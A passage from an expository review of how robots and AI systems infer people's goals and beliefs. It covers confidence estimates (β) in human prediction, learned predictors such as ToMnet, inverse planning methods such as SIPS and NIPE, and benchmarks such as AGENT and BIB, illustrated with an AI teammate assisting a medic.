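Earlier, developers using the rule treated β as a trait of the person and set it once. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats β as a measure of how well the model currently explains the person's behavior, and has the robot estimate it continually.

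Suppose the AI teammate expects the medic to walk to a stairwell. At each step she can go forwards, turn aside or turn back. Given that goal, turning aside is worth 1 less than going forwards, and turning back is worth 2 less. The system considers two values of β, 3 and 0, and starts with even odds. If β is 3, the choice rule gives a 95% chance that she goes forwards, 4.7% that she turns aside and 0.2% that she turns back. If β is 0, each has a chance of one in three. The medic takes two steps forwards and then turns aside twice to avoid broken glass, which the system cannot see. Bayes' rule gives these results:

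| What she has done so far | Probability that β is 3 | Predicted chance that her next step is forwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| One step forwards | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Two steps forwards | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Then one step aside | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Then another step aside | 0.14 | 0.42 |

By the last row, the system predicts a 42% chance that she goes forwards and about 29% for each of the other directions. The prediction has spread out because most of the probability is now on β = 0, which means she chooses at random. Random choice also provides the comparison that was missing for the radio remark. A step aside has a probability of 4.7% if the model fits and 33% if she chooses at random, so it counts as evidence against the model.

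Fisac and colleagues built this into the software of a small quadcopter that crosses a room where a person is walking. The quadcopter flies at up to 0.25 metres per second and the person walks at about 1, so it has to start avoiding her early. Its model assumes that she takes the most direct route to her goal. With each new measurement of her position, the software updates the probabilities of about ten values of β. Between measurements it makes these probabilities slightly more equal, so that older behaviour has less influence and the predictions can become more certain again after she takes a detour.

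The software then applies the choice rule repeatedly to calculate the probability that she will be in each place at each future moment. The likely places form a narrow strip leading to her goal when β is high and spread across the floor when β is low. The planner rejects any point on a route where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%, so the quadcopter keeps farther from her when the predictions are more spread out. To save time, the planner takes the highest risk at any single moment as the risk of the whole route. This underestimates the risk, but frequent replanning should make up for some of the difference.

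Fisac and colleagues tested the method by recording 48 walks by 16 people and replaying them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared a version that estimated β with one that always used a low value (0.05) and one that always used a high value (10).

In the first set of walks, people went straight to a goal that the quadcopter's model included, and all three versions did about equally well. In the second, people walked around a coffee spill that the model did not include. The version that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination faster than the other two, which came closer to people. In the third, people walked to two goals that the model included and then to one that it did not. All three versions kept similar distances, but the one that estimated β finished several seconds sooner.

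The people in these replayed recordings could not react to the quadcopter, and the tests involved only one person at a time. The research team also flew a real quadcopter around a walking person as a demonstration. Engineers are still developing the approach. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), for example, uses specialised hardware to speed up the calculation.

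The quadcopter had no information about the coffee but still avoided people. Detecting that its prediction is poor may be enough for a machine that only has to stay out of the way, but an AI teammate that has to decide whether to send a crew into a room also needs to identify why the prediction is poor.

### Learning less from a push that makes no sense

A poor fit is riskier in a system that learns from people, because the system may store the wrong lesson. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. A person can guide the arm through the whole movement (a demonstration) or push it while it is moving (a correction). The robot has to work out from this what the person cares about.

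For demonstrations, the robot's hypothesis space contained three concerns: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. The robot considered 19 ways of weighting these concerns and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and assigned a probability to each of the 171 combinations. If one weighting explains a demonstration well, the probability concentrates on that weighting at a high β, but if none does, the probability spreads over all the weightings at the lowest values of β.

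Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to demonstrate various concerns, some of which the hypothesis space left out.

| What people tried to do | In the hypothesis space? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right concern with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | No clear favourite, and low β |
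| The same, from another starting position | No | "Avoid the laptop", with high confidence, from some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right one from all 12 |

The third row shows the method failing. From the new starting position, some people's movements happened to keep the cup away from the laptop as well as from their bodies. A concern in the hypothesis space explained these movements well, so β stayed high even though the real reason was missing. The same problem arises with the medic's "leave this one", because "more urgent case" explains it fairly well.

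Corrections need a quicker calculation, since the robot has to respond while the person is still pushing. Bobu and colleagues had it compare the push with the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the concerns it can represent:

β = k / (2λ × (strength of the push² − strength of the gentlest push²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ measures how much people dislike effort. Suppose the squared strength of a push is 10. The difference is 1 if 9 would have been enough, but it is 9 if 1 would have been enough, which makes β nine times lower. A person who seems to have wasted that much effort was probably trying to change something else.

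The robot uses β to estimate p, the probability that the push was about a concern it can represent. To calibrate this step, the researchers used earlier pushes for which they knew the right answer, because they had told people what to correct. The size of each lesson is then:

change in weights = learning rate × p × change in what the robot measures

Suppose a robot can represent only the cup's height above the table. Someone twists the robot's hand to hold the cup upright and accidentally lowers it by four centimetres. Ordinary learning methods in effect set p to 1, so the robot learns to carry cups lower. If p is 0.1, it makes a tenth of that adjustment, but it still doesn't learn that cups should be upright.

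In a user study, 12 people corrected the arm in four tasks, two of which involved a concern that the robot could not represent. They used both the new method and an ordinary one with fixed β, without being told how either worked. The robot's final movements were about equally close to the target with both methods when it could represent the concern. When it could not, they were significantly closer with the new method (p = 0.001, so chance alone would produce such a gap about once in a thousand studies). The robot's weights also shifted around less as it learned.

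Participants also reported that the robot learned fewer wrong lessons and that they had less need to undo their own corrections. But they didn't find that it completed the task better or better understood what they wanted. The method seems to keep the robot from learning the wrong lesson without teaching it the right one. The study had only 12 participants, 10 of whom had a technical background.

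### An erratic person or a missing reason?

A low β has more than one possible cause, and the estimate alone does not distinguish them. An exhausted medic who wanders along a corridor and an alert one who goes around a gas leak may both have an estimated β of 0.1. The AI teammate should lighten the first medic's workload, but warn the whole crew about the route the second one avoided.

Bobu and colleagues accept a version of this objection, acknowledging that their approach cannot tell a missing hypothesis from a wrong choice rule. In their table task, the ideal movement under the robot's formula lowers the cup to the table at once and keeps it there, but most people lowered it gradually because that felt natural. The robot could represent what they wanted, and their movements were not erratic, but its model of how people act on what they want was wrong.

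The objection matters less where the right response is the same whatever the cause. The quadcopter should keep its distance from a walker it cannot predict, whether she is drunk or avoiding a spill. A robot arm should learn less from a push it cannot explain.

More data can also help the system tell noise from a missing reason. If a person is somewhat erratic but wants something in the hypothesis space, many observations should produce a low β and a clear favourite. When Bobu and colleagues combined all 12 laptop demonstrations, the most likely β fell to about 1, from about 100 for a good single demonstration, because two people had come too close to the laptop. Yet the probability was more concentrated on the right concern. When they combined the 12 demonstrations about the person's body, there was no clear favourite and β fell further. So when β is low, a flat result suggests a missing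 reason and a peak suggests noise. This is only a rule of thumb, because someone who acts completely at random also gives a flat result, and a missing reason can produce a false peak, as it did with the laptop.

Detection is hardest when β stays high. Bobu and colleagues call this perhaps the biggest limitation of their method, and they expect it to get worse as systems consider more hypotheses, because one of them will nearly always fit. A single cue can also reveal very little. Suppose the developers add "some other reason" to the original three explanations, with a prior of 0.05, and treat 20 common radio remarks as equally likely under it. The medic's remark, "Leave this one", then has a likelihood of 0.05, and multiplying that by the prior gives 0.0025. The same products for the original three explanations total 0.055. The probability of "some other reason" therefore falls from 5% to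 about 4%, so the remark slightly raises the probability the system gives to its original list.

Then the medic tapes the door shut. If people almost never do this for any of the listed reasons (0.001), and its likelihood under "some other reason" is again 0.05, the probability of "some other reason" rises to 69%. Several cues of different kinds are more likely to expose a missing reason, because a wrong explanation is less likely to fit them all. The 0.05 is a guess, since developers cannot know how people behave for reasons nobody has thought of.

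A system with evidence that its hypotheses may be missing a reason still has to find that reason, either by generating new candidates or by asking the medic. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone should stop and ask when β is low under every hypothesis. Other methods keep a set of plausible explanations and ask when more than one is left.

Another way to notice a misreading is to watch how people react after the machine acts on it. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026) presents a competition to detect robots' errors from the faces, speech and body language of the people around them. In this third edition, entrants also have to anticipate errors before they fully show. The organisers released raw webcam video, with uneven lighting and camera angles, instead of pre-extracted features. Watching people's reactions doesn't require a list of reasons, so a missing reason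 can't mislead the system in the same way.

But a reaction shows that something has gone wrong without showing what. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) criticises research on robot failures in general for dealing with visible symptoms and lacking a unified way to represent mismatches between what people assume and what the robot perceives. If the medic frowns when the AI teammate says that a crew is on its way to the room, the AI may have misunderstood her remark, interrupted her at a bad moment or named the wrong room.

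## Do learned predictors or explicit models of planning carry over better?

A new medic joins the crew, and the exercise moves to a building the AI teammate has no recordings of. How well its likelihoods hold there may depend on whether it learned them from the past behaviour of many agents or derived them from a model of how an agent plans. An agent is anything that acts towards a goal. In most of the experiments below, it is a small program moving through a simulated maze, so the results are only indirect evidence about people.

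### A network that learns to size up strangers

The best-known learned predictor is ToMnet, which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) presented in *Machine Theory of Mind*. In each of many training encounters, the network received recordings of one agent in earlier mazes and had to predict what that agent would do in a new maze, without being told the agent's goal or type. The agent changed from one encounter to the next, so memorising individuals didn't help, and the network had to learn to predict an unfamiliar agent's behaviour from a little evidence. Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning.

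ToMnet has three parts, which learn together.

| Part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Character net | Recordings of the agent's earlier episodes | A list of numbers describing what sort of agent it is |
| Mental-state net | The agent's actions so far in the current episode, and the character numbers | A list of numbers describing its present state |
| Prediction net | Both lists and the current layout of the maze | Probabilities for its next action, the objects it will collect and the places it will visit |

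The connections ToMnet learns in training act as a prior about agents in general, which the character numbers update into a posterior about the agent being observed. In one experiment, each agent preferred one of four coloured objects, and a fifth of the agents also received a large penalty for every step. If an agent had once taken a long route to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange again from any starting point. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take the nearest one next time.

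In their main experiments, Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet on new agents of familiar kinds. They trained it on 120 agents, some blind, some with sight but no memory, and some with both. They then tested it on another 120 that had the same designs and preferences and differed only in the random numbers that had started their training. In a simpler experiment, the researchers did change the kind of agent. A ToMnet trained on agents with nearly fixed habits predicted erratic agents less well than one trained on erratic agents, although a ToMnet trained on both kinds handled both.

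The network did better with an unfamiliar event. Rabinowitz and colleagues built a maze version of the Sally-Anne test, in which an agent saw its favourite object, walked away to step on a marked square, and then came back for the object. Sometimes the objects swapped places as the agent reached the square. If the agent was too far away to see the swap, it went back to the old location. ToMnet received the whole maze, including the swap, and still predicted that the agent would go to the old location. It made much the same predictions when its training had included no swaps. It had apparently learned a general link between what an agent can see and what it does next.

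ToMnet learned that link imprecisely and gave some probability to agents reacting to changes well outside their view. An AI teammate with the same fault would sometimes assume that the medic had noticed a casualty she could not have seen. Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a version that predicted where an agent believed each object to be, but the training required the agents to report their beliefs at every step. The researchers do not expect this to scale to people, who report far less. In all the experiments, ToMnet could also observe everything in the maze, whereas a crew's helmet cameras miss a lot.

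### Working backwards from a plan

Baker and colleagues' inverse planning doesn't need recordings of past behaviour. A programmer supplies a map and a list of possible goals. For each goal, the program calculates the length of the shortest route from every position on the map. The choice rule with β turns these lengths into a probability for each possible step, and Bayes' rule turns the observed steps into a probability for each goal. If someone moves a wall, the program recalculates the routes without relearning anything. This is the main reason to expect the method to work in a building it has no recordings from.

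One drawback is the amount of calculation, because the program has to solve the route problem for every goal and every position before it can interpret the first step. Each position also has to include everything else that matters to the plan, such as which doors are open and who holds which key, so the number of positions grows very fast.

The other drawback is that the choice rule treats each mistake as independent of the others. Suppose the medic is standing at a reception desk. She may want to go upstairs, which requires the key on the desk because the stairwell is locked, or she may want to reach a supply room next to the stairwell door. She leaves the key, walks six steps to the stairwell, stops, and walks six steps back. Suppose also that each step in the right direction has a probability of 0.95 and each step in the wrong direction 0.05. If she wants to go upstairs, her first six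 steps were wrong, since they took her away from the key, and the next six were right. If she wants the supply room, the first six were right and the next six wrong. The likelihood is 0.95⁶ × 0.05⁶ either way, so the whole walk gives the system no evidence for one goal over the other, whereas a human observer would guess at once that she wants to go upstairs and forgot the key.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) attributes the mistake to planning instead. Its modelled agent considers a limited number of possibilities, commits to the most promising partial plan it has found, carries that out, and plans again when the partial plan ends or something unexpected happens. Under this model, all twelve of the medic's steps follow from one lapse, in which she planned as far as the stairwell door without thinking about the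 lock. If she makes that lapse on one in ten trips upstairs, but turns round at the door of a supply room she wants to enter only one time in a hundred, then even odds become 10 to 1 that she is going upstairs.

The inference method Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) maintains multiple hypotheses, each combining a goal with the partial plan the agent may have formed so far.

1. The program draws goals from the prior and lets the modelled planner produce a partial plan for each.
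2. When a new observation arrives, hypotheses that predicted it gain weight and the others lose weight.
3. If a hypothesis has run out of planned steps, or its plan did not anticipate the current situation, the program extends that plan. It leaves the other plans alone, which saves most of the calculation.
4. When a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, the program copies the strong ones and drops the weak ones. An optional further step brings back goals that it dropped too early.

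This lets SIPS infer what an agent wanted even when its plan fails. In one maze, gems lie behind locked doors and each key works only once. An agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, then gets stuck because it didn't collect two other keys first. SIPS still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, even though the agent can no longer reach it. A helper that made this inference could bring the keys the agent needs.

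Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with two versions of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the older approach of solving every goal in advance. The ordinary version sampled up to 250,000 situations at random. The "oracle" version received the test paths beforehand, which would be impossible in live use, so that it could focus its calculations on the situations that would occur. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of a path, and its average calculation time per step.

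| Problem | Possible goals | SIPS | Ordinary baseline | Oracle baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi picking up a passenger | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

The ordinary baseline's scores of 33% and 5% are no better than guessing, because it had not finished its calculation on problems of that size. On the taxi problem, which has only 125 possible situations, SIPS was ahead a quarter of the way along the path (53% against 33%), but the baseline was ahead by the end. At the three-quarter mark, the oracle version was ahead of SIPS on all four problems. The advantage of SIPS therefore comes more from avoiding needless calculation than from a better theory of how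 agents err.

The theory of error does matter for agreement with people, though the evidence comes from a small pilot study with eight volunteers. They watched ten paths, six of them clumsy or failed, and judged which gem the agent wanted. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of the oracle baseline, which kept rating the wrong gem as the likely goal after an agent had turned back.

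Most of the clumsy paths in these tests came from the planning model that SIPS assumes, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried paths from other sources. When simulated agents spelled words using a cruder rule of thumb than SIPS expected, SIPS's accuracy fell from 87% to 43%, partly because such agents behave erratically and are hard for any observer to read. When five real people did the tasks, SIPS identified the right gem in 79% of cases, compared with 73% for simulated agents that matched the model, and the right word in 73%, compared with 87%. The planner thus carried over fairly well from simulated agents to a few people solving puzzles with known rules.

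### The same new scenes for both designs

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) compared the two designs on the same material, which the tests described so far did not do. They used *AGENT*, a set of 8,400 short 3D animations based on experiments with infants. A ball, cone or cube moves towards objects and meets walls, gaps, ramps and platforms on the way. One or more clips first show how this character usually behaves. A test clip then shows it behaving either as expected or surprisingly, and the system rates how surprising the clip is. The system's score is the share of pairs in which it rates the surprising clip higher than the expected one, so guessing would score 50%.

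The animations cover four scenarios.

- Goal preferences. The character has always gone to one of two objects. A clip in which it goes to the other is surprising, wherever the objects now stand.
- Action efficiency. The character has been jumping over a wall. Once the wall has gone, another jump is surprising.
- Unobserved constraints. The character takes a curved path behind a screen. The screen drops, and the absence of anything that would justify the curve is surprising.
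- Cost-reward trade-offs. The character has climbed a higher obstacle for one object than it would for another. When both are on offer, going to the second is surprising.

The learned system, ToMnet-G, was a ToMnet adapted to these scenes. The explicit one, BIPaCK, rebuilds each scene in a physics simulator using simple blocks and spheres. It estimates how much the character values each object and how much effort it is willing to spend, first from the training clips and then from the clips of this particular character. It plans the path such a character should take and measures how far the observed path departs from it:

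P(observed path) ∝ exp(−0.2 × distance from the planned path)

Both systems received the exact position, size and colour of everything in the scene, so neither had to interpret video. Shu and colleagues first trained and tested them on the same types of clip, then left one type within a scenario out of training, and then a whole scenario. For the human baseline, 300 people rated a quarter of the test clips.

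| Condition | One human observer | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types of clip seen in training | 91% | 90% | 96% |
| One type held out | n/a | 65% | 94% |
| One scenario held out | n/a | 71% | 94% |

In familiar conditions, the learned system looked about as good as a person, but results on the held-out clips showed that it sometimes got the right answer without using the character's preference. In two types of goal-preference clip, the object the character liked less always stood behind the harder obstacle, so ToMnet-G could succeed by predicting that the character would avoid obstacles, and it scored 100%. In the two types where the obstacles were equal, it scored only 57% and 67%, even though it had seen those types in training.

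ToMnet-G failed most clearly on a type of clip whose surprising version showed the character passing through a solid wall. It scored 100% after training on such clips and 5% when they were held out. The 5% is far worse than guessing, and means that the model nearly always rated walking through the wall as less surprising than taking the proper route. BIPaCK scored 100% in both cases because its simulator does not let a character through a wall.

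BIPaCK's accuracy fell to between 75% and 85% with one type of low wall. It had learned slightly wrong values for effort, so it predicted that the character would walk round the wall when the character actually jumped over it. The clips of each character partly corrected this error, and without them accuracy would have dropped by another 10 to 15%.

These results strongly favour the planner, but the test suited it. Every character in *AGENT* wants an object and takes an efficient path to it, as BIPaCK assumes, because Shu and colleagues generated the animations that way. The held-out tests included new walls and ramps but no characters with habits, false beliefs or rules to follow, so the previous section's problem of a wrong model of behaviour hardly arose.

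### What the networks learned from 28,000 mazes

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) is a harder test for learned predictors. Shapes move through flat mazes seen from above. Each episode has eight introductory clips followed by a test clip, which shows either an expected or an unexpected outcome. The 28,000 training episodes include the elements of the tests, but never in the combinations tested. In some training episodes, for instance, a shape consistently chooses one of two objects right beside it, and in others a shape crosses the maze to reach a single object. In the test, a network must predict that a shape will cross the maze to the object it prefers.

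Gandhi and colleagues tried three networks modelled on ToMnet. Two predicted the shape's next action. One of these treated the frames of a clip separately, and the other treated them as a sequence. The third network predicted the next video frame. All three learned the training tasks. The scores are again the share of pairs put in the right order, and guessing would score 50%.

| What the network should expect | Action, separate frames | Action, sequence | Next frame |
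|---|---|---|---|
| A shape goes to its preferred object after the two objects swap places | 26.3% | 48.3% | 47.6% |
| A preference belongs to one shape and tells us nothing about another | 48.7% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| A shape takes the efficient path, even if another would take no longer | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| A shape that has always wandered may go on wandering | 73.8% | 56.5% | 50.1% |
| With no barrier, a shape goes straight to its object and ignores the key | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
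| A shape fetches the key when a barrier surrounds its object | 47.1% | 56.8% | 62.9% |

The networks scored high in the third and fifth rows because they predicted that any shape would take a short path to an object, usually the nearest one, and that rule happens to give the right answer there. It fails wherever the answer depends on what that particular shape wants or has to do first. The first network scored 26.3% because the preferred object stayed in roughly the same place during the introduction, and the network learned the place instead of the object. An AI teammate could make the same error with a medic who has gone to the east wing six times because the worst casualties were there, and send her equipment east again when the worst casualties are in the west.

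The benchmark's correct answers come from earlier research on infants. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether infants had the same expectations about these mazes. In the study, 11-month-olds watched the clips over Zoom while researchers measured how long they looked, since infants tend to look longer at what surprises them. In the larger of two experiments, with 47 to 49 infants per task, the infants were surprised in two of the six tasks. They expected a shape to go to its usual object rather than its usual place, and a shape that had been efficient to remain so. The first result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), but it had also appeared in the smaller experiment. In the other four tasks, the infants looked about equally long at both outcomes.

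The same networks did not respond like the infants. Stojnić and colleagues also compared the infants with an imaginary observer that is never surprised, and it matched them more closely than any network did (an average error of 0.143, against 0.297 to 0.492). This is partly because the infants reacted so little in four of the tasks. Judged against the infants, the networks' serious failure is the one in the first row of the table, on something that 11-month-olds understand. Their failure to tie a preference to one shape seems less serious, because these infants showed no sign of doing so either.

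In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold applied a video transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of a clip to each other. It matched the infants' reactions more closely than earlier networks had, though a close look at its errors still revealed problems. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) describes further tasks by Li and colleagues (2024), in which neural networks again had trouble attributing goals.

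Researchers have been slow to apply explicit models to this benchmark because its raw videos do not label which shapes are agents, objects or walls. Stojnić and colleagues identify this as the obstacle to applying inverse planning to video in general. It does not rule out explicit models, however. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) applies a Bayesian model that spans several agents and several clips of each.

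### Learning about others from oneself

Working with an agent is harder in one respect than predicting its behavior in a clip, because a partner also reacts to what the predictor does. In *MetaMind*, Wang, Shelim and colleagues (2026) train programs that have to act as a team without exchanging messages. Each program first learns to infer its own goals and beliefs from its own actions, and can check its answers against its internal records. It then applies the same inference to its teammates' actions, so nobody has to label the teammates' mental states. This removes one of the obstacles that Rabinowitz and colleagues saw.

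In simulated battles based on the game StarCraft, Wang and colleagues report a win rate 54% higher than that of comparable systems without central control when training time was limited. They also report that their programs adapted 2.4 times as well from a few examples as centrally trained systems. No people took part in these battles. The method assumes that others act for the same reasons the program would, which is reasonable for a teammate of similar design but may be less so for a medic, who has different knowledge and training and gets tired.

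Wang and colleagues try to guard against misreading ambiguous actions by having the program check whether the goal and belief it inferred would reproduce what it observed. This rules out explanations that do not fit, but all three explanations of why the medic walked past the door would pass. Their proof that goals can be identified does not cover this case, because it applies only where different goals lead to distinguishable behaviour.

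### Who supplies the model of the new place?

The explicit planners transferred well largely because programmers had already given them the knowledge they needed for new situations. In *AGENT*, the planner received the exact position of every object in each unfamiliar scene, and a physics simulator that worked for ramps as well as walls. In the SIPS experiments, it had written rules for what each action requires and changes. ToMnet-G received the same positions as the planner in *AGENT* but had to learn from examples what a wall does. The comparison therefore shows the value of knowing how the world works more than it shows whether Bayesian inference is better than a neural network. Shu and colleagues similarly think a system needs such knowledge, either built in or learned, and suggest that a network might acquire it through pre-training on a wider variety of physical scenes.

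For the AI teammate, this knowledge would include a current floor plan, the state of every door, the position of every casualty and the way smoke spreads. A fire changes all of these within minutes. If the plan shows a stairwell as open but rubble has blocked it, the system will take the medic's detour as a sign that she wants to go somewhere else. Skalse and Abate found that almost no behavioural model can tolerate this kind of error. A planner that is given a model of the world therefore carries over to new buildings only while somebody keeps that model correct.

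The choice between the designs also depends on what is new. The planner has the advantage in a new building if it has a map. It has more trouble with a new medic whose service trains her to walk the whole corridor first, because her route looks inefficient for every goal it considers. A learned predictor could pick up the habit from a few recordings if its training had included similar services, but would probably miss it otherwise. The planner cannot interpret new hand signals, because the efficiency of a route does not determine what a raised fist means. Someone has to write down the meaning or collect examples for a network to learn from.

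Speed also matters. With 20 possible goals, SIPS took an average of 28 seconds per step, including its start-up time, which is long enough for the medic to reach another corridor. Rabinowitz and colleagues chose a neural network partly because it can predict quickly once trained. They also argue that writing models of minds by hand becomes less feasible as agents and tasks grow more complex.

One compromise is to let networks interpret the camera images and leave the reasoning about goals to a planner. Shu and colleagues suggest training such components separately, each on suitable data. Errors from the cameras and networks would still affect the planner's conclusions, and reconstructing an accurate scene from real images was an open problem when they wrote. For an AI teammate in a building with a good floor plan and working position sensors, an explicit model of planning still seems the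 safer choice for judging where someone is going.

SIPS, though, chose among 3 to 20 goals that programmers had written down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people pursue an endless variety of goals, which often serve further goals. They propose generating candidate goals from a grammar, a set of rules for combining simple goals into larger ones.

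## How can a system consider goals and beliefs that nobody listed in advance?

A grammar of goals and beliefs would let the AI teammate represent a state nobody wrote down, such as the medic's belief that a floor is unsafe. But it would also produce more states than the system could score. If the medic could believe that each of 20 rooms is empty, occupied or unsafe, there would be about 3.5 billion (3²⁰) possible combinations of beliefs.

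The computation needed for exact inverse planning grows with the number of goals times the planning effort per step times the number of steps. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied this problem using Block Words, a game in which an observer guesses which word someone is spelling with lettered blocks. Nine to eleven blocks can spell between about 150 and 800 English words, and scoring all of them took more than seven seconds per move on a laptop. A shorter list of common words would save time but could leave out the right one.

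### Guess from cues, then check against a plan

People seem to avoid this problem by considering only what the scene suggests. When a friend gets up and walks to the kitchen, an observer thinks of tea or a snack and ignores nearly everything else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extended the SIPS method, described in the previous section, to work in a similar way.

As in SIPS, the program models a person who replans as she goes. It assumes she picks each action by the choice rule with β, and it gives common goals a higher prior. It draws candidate goals from statistics about which subgoals occur together. For example, someone who has boiled a kettle may want tea, and someone who has put "n" on top of "g" may be spelling "song".

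After each action, the program goes through these steps.

1. It proposes a fixed number of new goals that the latest action or situation suggests.
2. For each new goal, it simulates the person's plans from the start and calculates how probable her actions so far would be.
3. It gives each new goal a weight, using the formula below.
4. It updates the weights of the older goals and, as SIPS does, drops weak goals so that the collection does not keep growing.

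weight of a new goal = P(goal) × P(actions so far | goal) / Q(goal | latest cue)

Q is the probability that the cue makes the program propose this goal. Dividing by Q stops a goal from gaining weight merely because the program proposes it often. Suppose the medic takes a rope from the truck and walks to the lift. In ten proposals prompted by the rope, the program suggests lowering a casualty from a window six times and climbing down the lift shaft twice. Her actions rule out the other two proposals.

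| | Lower a casualty from a window | Climb down the lift shaft |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Likelihood of her actions | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Chance of being the next proposal (Q) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weight of each copy | 0.0017 | 0.0200 |
| Copies | 6 | 2 |
| Share of the total weight | 20% | 80% |

Without the division by Q, the shares would be 43% and 57%.

The check against a plan matters when a cue is misleading. In an example from the paper, someone puts "i" on top of "n" and "k", which brings "pink" to mind, and then puts "t" on top of "p". The letters still suggest "pink", but the weight of that guess drops sharply because a person who wanted to spell it would have no reason to cover the "p".

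Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the program with 100 people, each of whom watched 8 of 16 scenarios. The video paused at set points so people could type any words they thought likely and remove earlier guesses. The researchers measured how much the program's probabilities overlapped with people's guesses, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Overlap with people | Average probability of the right word | Time per action |
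|---|---|---|---|
| Score every word | 0.31 | 0.153 | 7.31 s |
| Propose and check, 2 candidates | 0.35 | 0.177 | 0.08 s |
| Propose and check, 50 candidates | 0.34 | 0.178 | 0.95 s |
| Propose without checking, 50 candidates | 0.32 | 0.146 | 0.003 s |

The program was about as accurate as the exhaustive method with a small fraction of the computation. The evidence that people think this way is weaker. The differences in overlap are small, the researchers chose the program's settings to match the same people, and two groups of people overlapped more with each other (0.44) than with any program. The clearest support comes from scenarios like the "pink" example, where people and the full program were both considerably more accurate than proposals alone.

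Two candidates may be enough to imitate a person, but an AI teammate would need more. With two candidates, the probability of the right word had a standard deviation of 0.218 between runs, which was larger than its average. With 50, the standard deviation fell to 0.049.

### Turning a description into a planning problem

In Block Words, programmers supplied the rules of the game and the word statistics behind the proposals. Language models can supply such knowledge from ordinary text. They could also judge goals directly, but *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a case in which a model wrote about how to narrow down the listed goals and then kept all of them. The systems below therefore use a language model for some steps and an explicit calculation for others.

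In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-3.5 to translate descriptions of a game show into a formal planning language, with two or three worked translations as a guide. In the game, a player, Alice, is trying to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy. In one possible description, two trophies are behind yellow doors, each key opens only doors of its own colour, and Alice has picked up a red key. The system discards translated code that fails a set of validity tests, generates a map that fits the description, and finds the most efficient route to each trophy. It then uses inverse planning to estimate the probability that Alice is trying to reach each one.

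The team wrote 18 scenarios and recruited 46 people to rate how likely each trophy was to be the goal. NIPE's probabilities correlated with the average ratings at 0.93, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5 when these models answered directly. The gap was widest under an unusual rule that keys opened only doors of a different colour, where GPT-4's answers had almost no correlation with people's. In one scenario, Alice walked four steps south, past the silver trophy three steps away and towards the bronze one five steps away. People and NIPE favoured bronze, but both language models favoured silver.

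GPT-3.5 was therefore much more useful for translating than for judging goals. This suggests that a crew leader could explain a new rule to the AI teammate in a sentence, without a programmer having to encode it. NIPE handled unfamiliar rules and layouts, but every scenario listed the same three trophies as possible goals, so it never had to generate an unlisted one.

### Letting the system choose what to model

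NIPE's designers decided in advance that the system would infer a goal. In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) designed a system that selects whether to consider a goal, a belief, an observation or some combination of these for each question. Given a story and a question about someone's mental state, a language model extracts what the person did and said, proposes the smallest set of hidden variables that might answer the question, and suggests possible values for each. It also estimates the probabilities that link the variables, such as how likely someone is to open a microwave if she wants salmon and believes it is inside. The system then uses Bayes' rule to combine these estimates.

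To decide whether the model is good enough, the system calculates its utility:

utility = −entropy of the answer − 0.02 × number of hidden variables

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 0.693 when two answers have half each. If the utility is below −0.693, the system tries adding another variable, and if that doesn't help enough, it includes an earlier moment in the story.

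In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop, and a monkey then damages them without her knowledge. She starts arranging the roses. AutoToM's first model contains what she observed and what she believes, and it gives a 50% chance that she thinks the roses are fresh. The model's utility is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, which is too low, so the system adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. Someone with that goal would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged, so the probability rises to 97% and the utility to −0.195.

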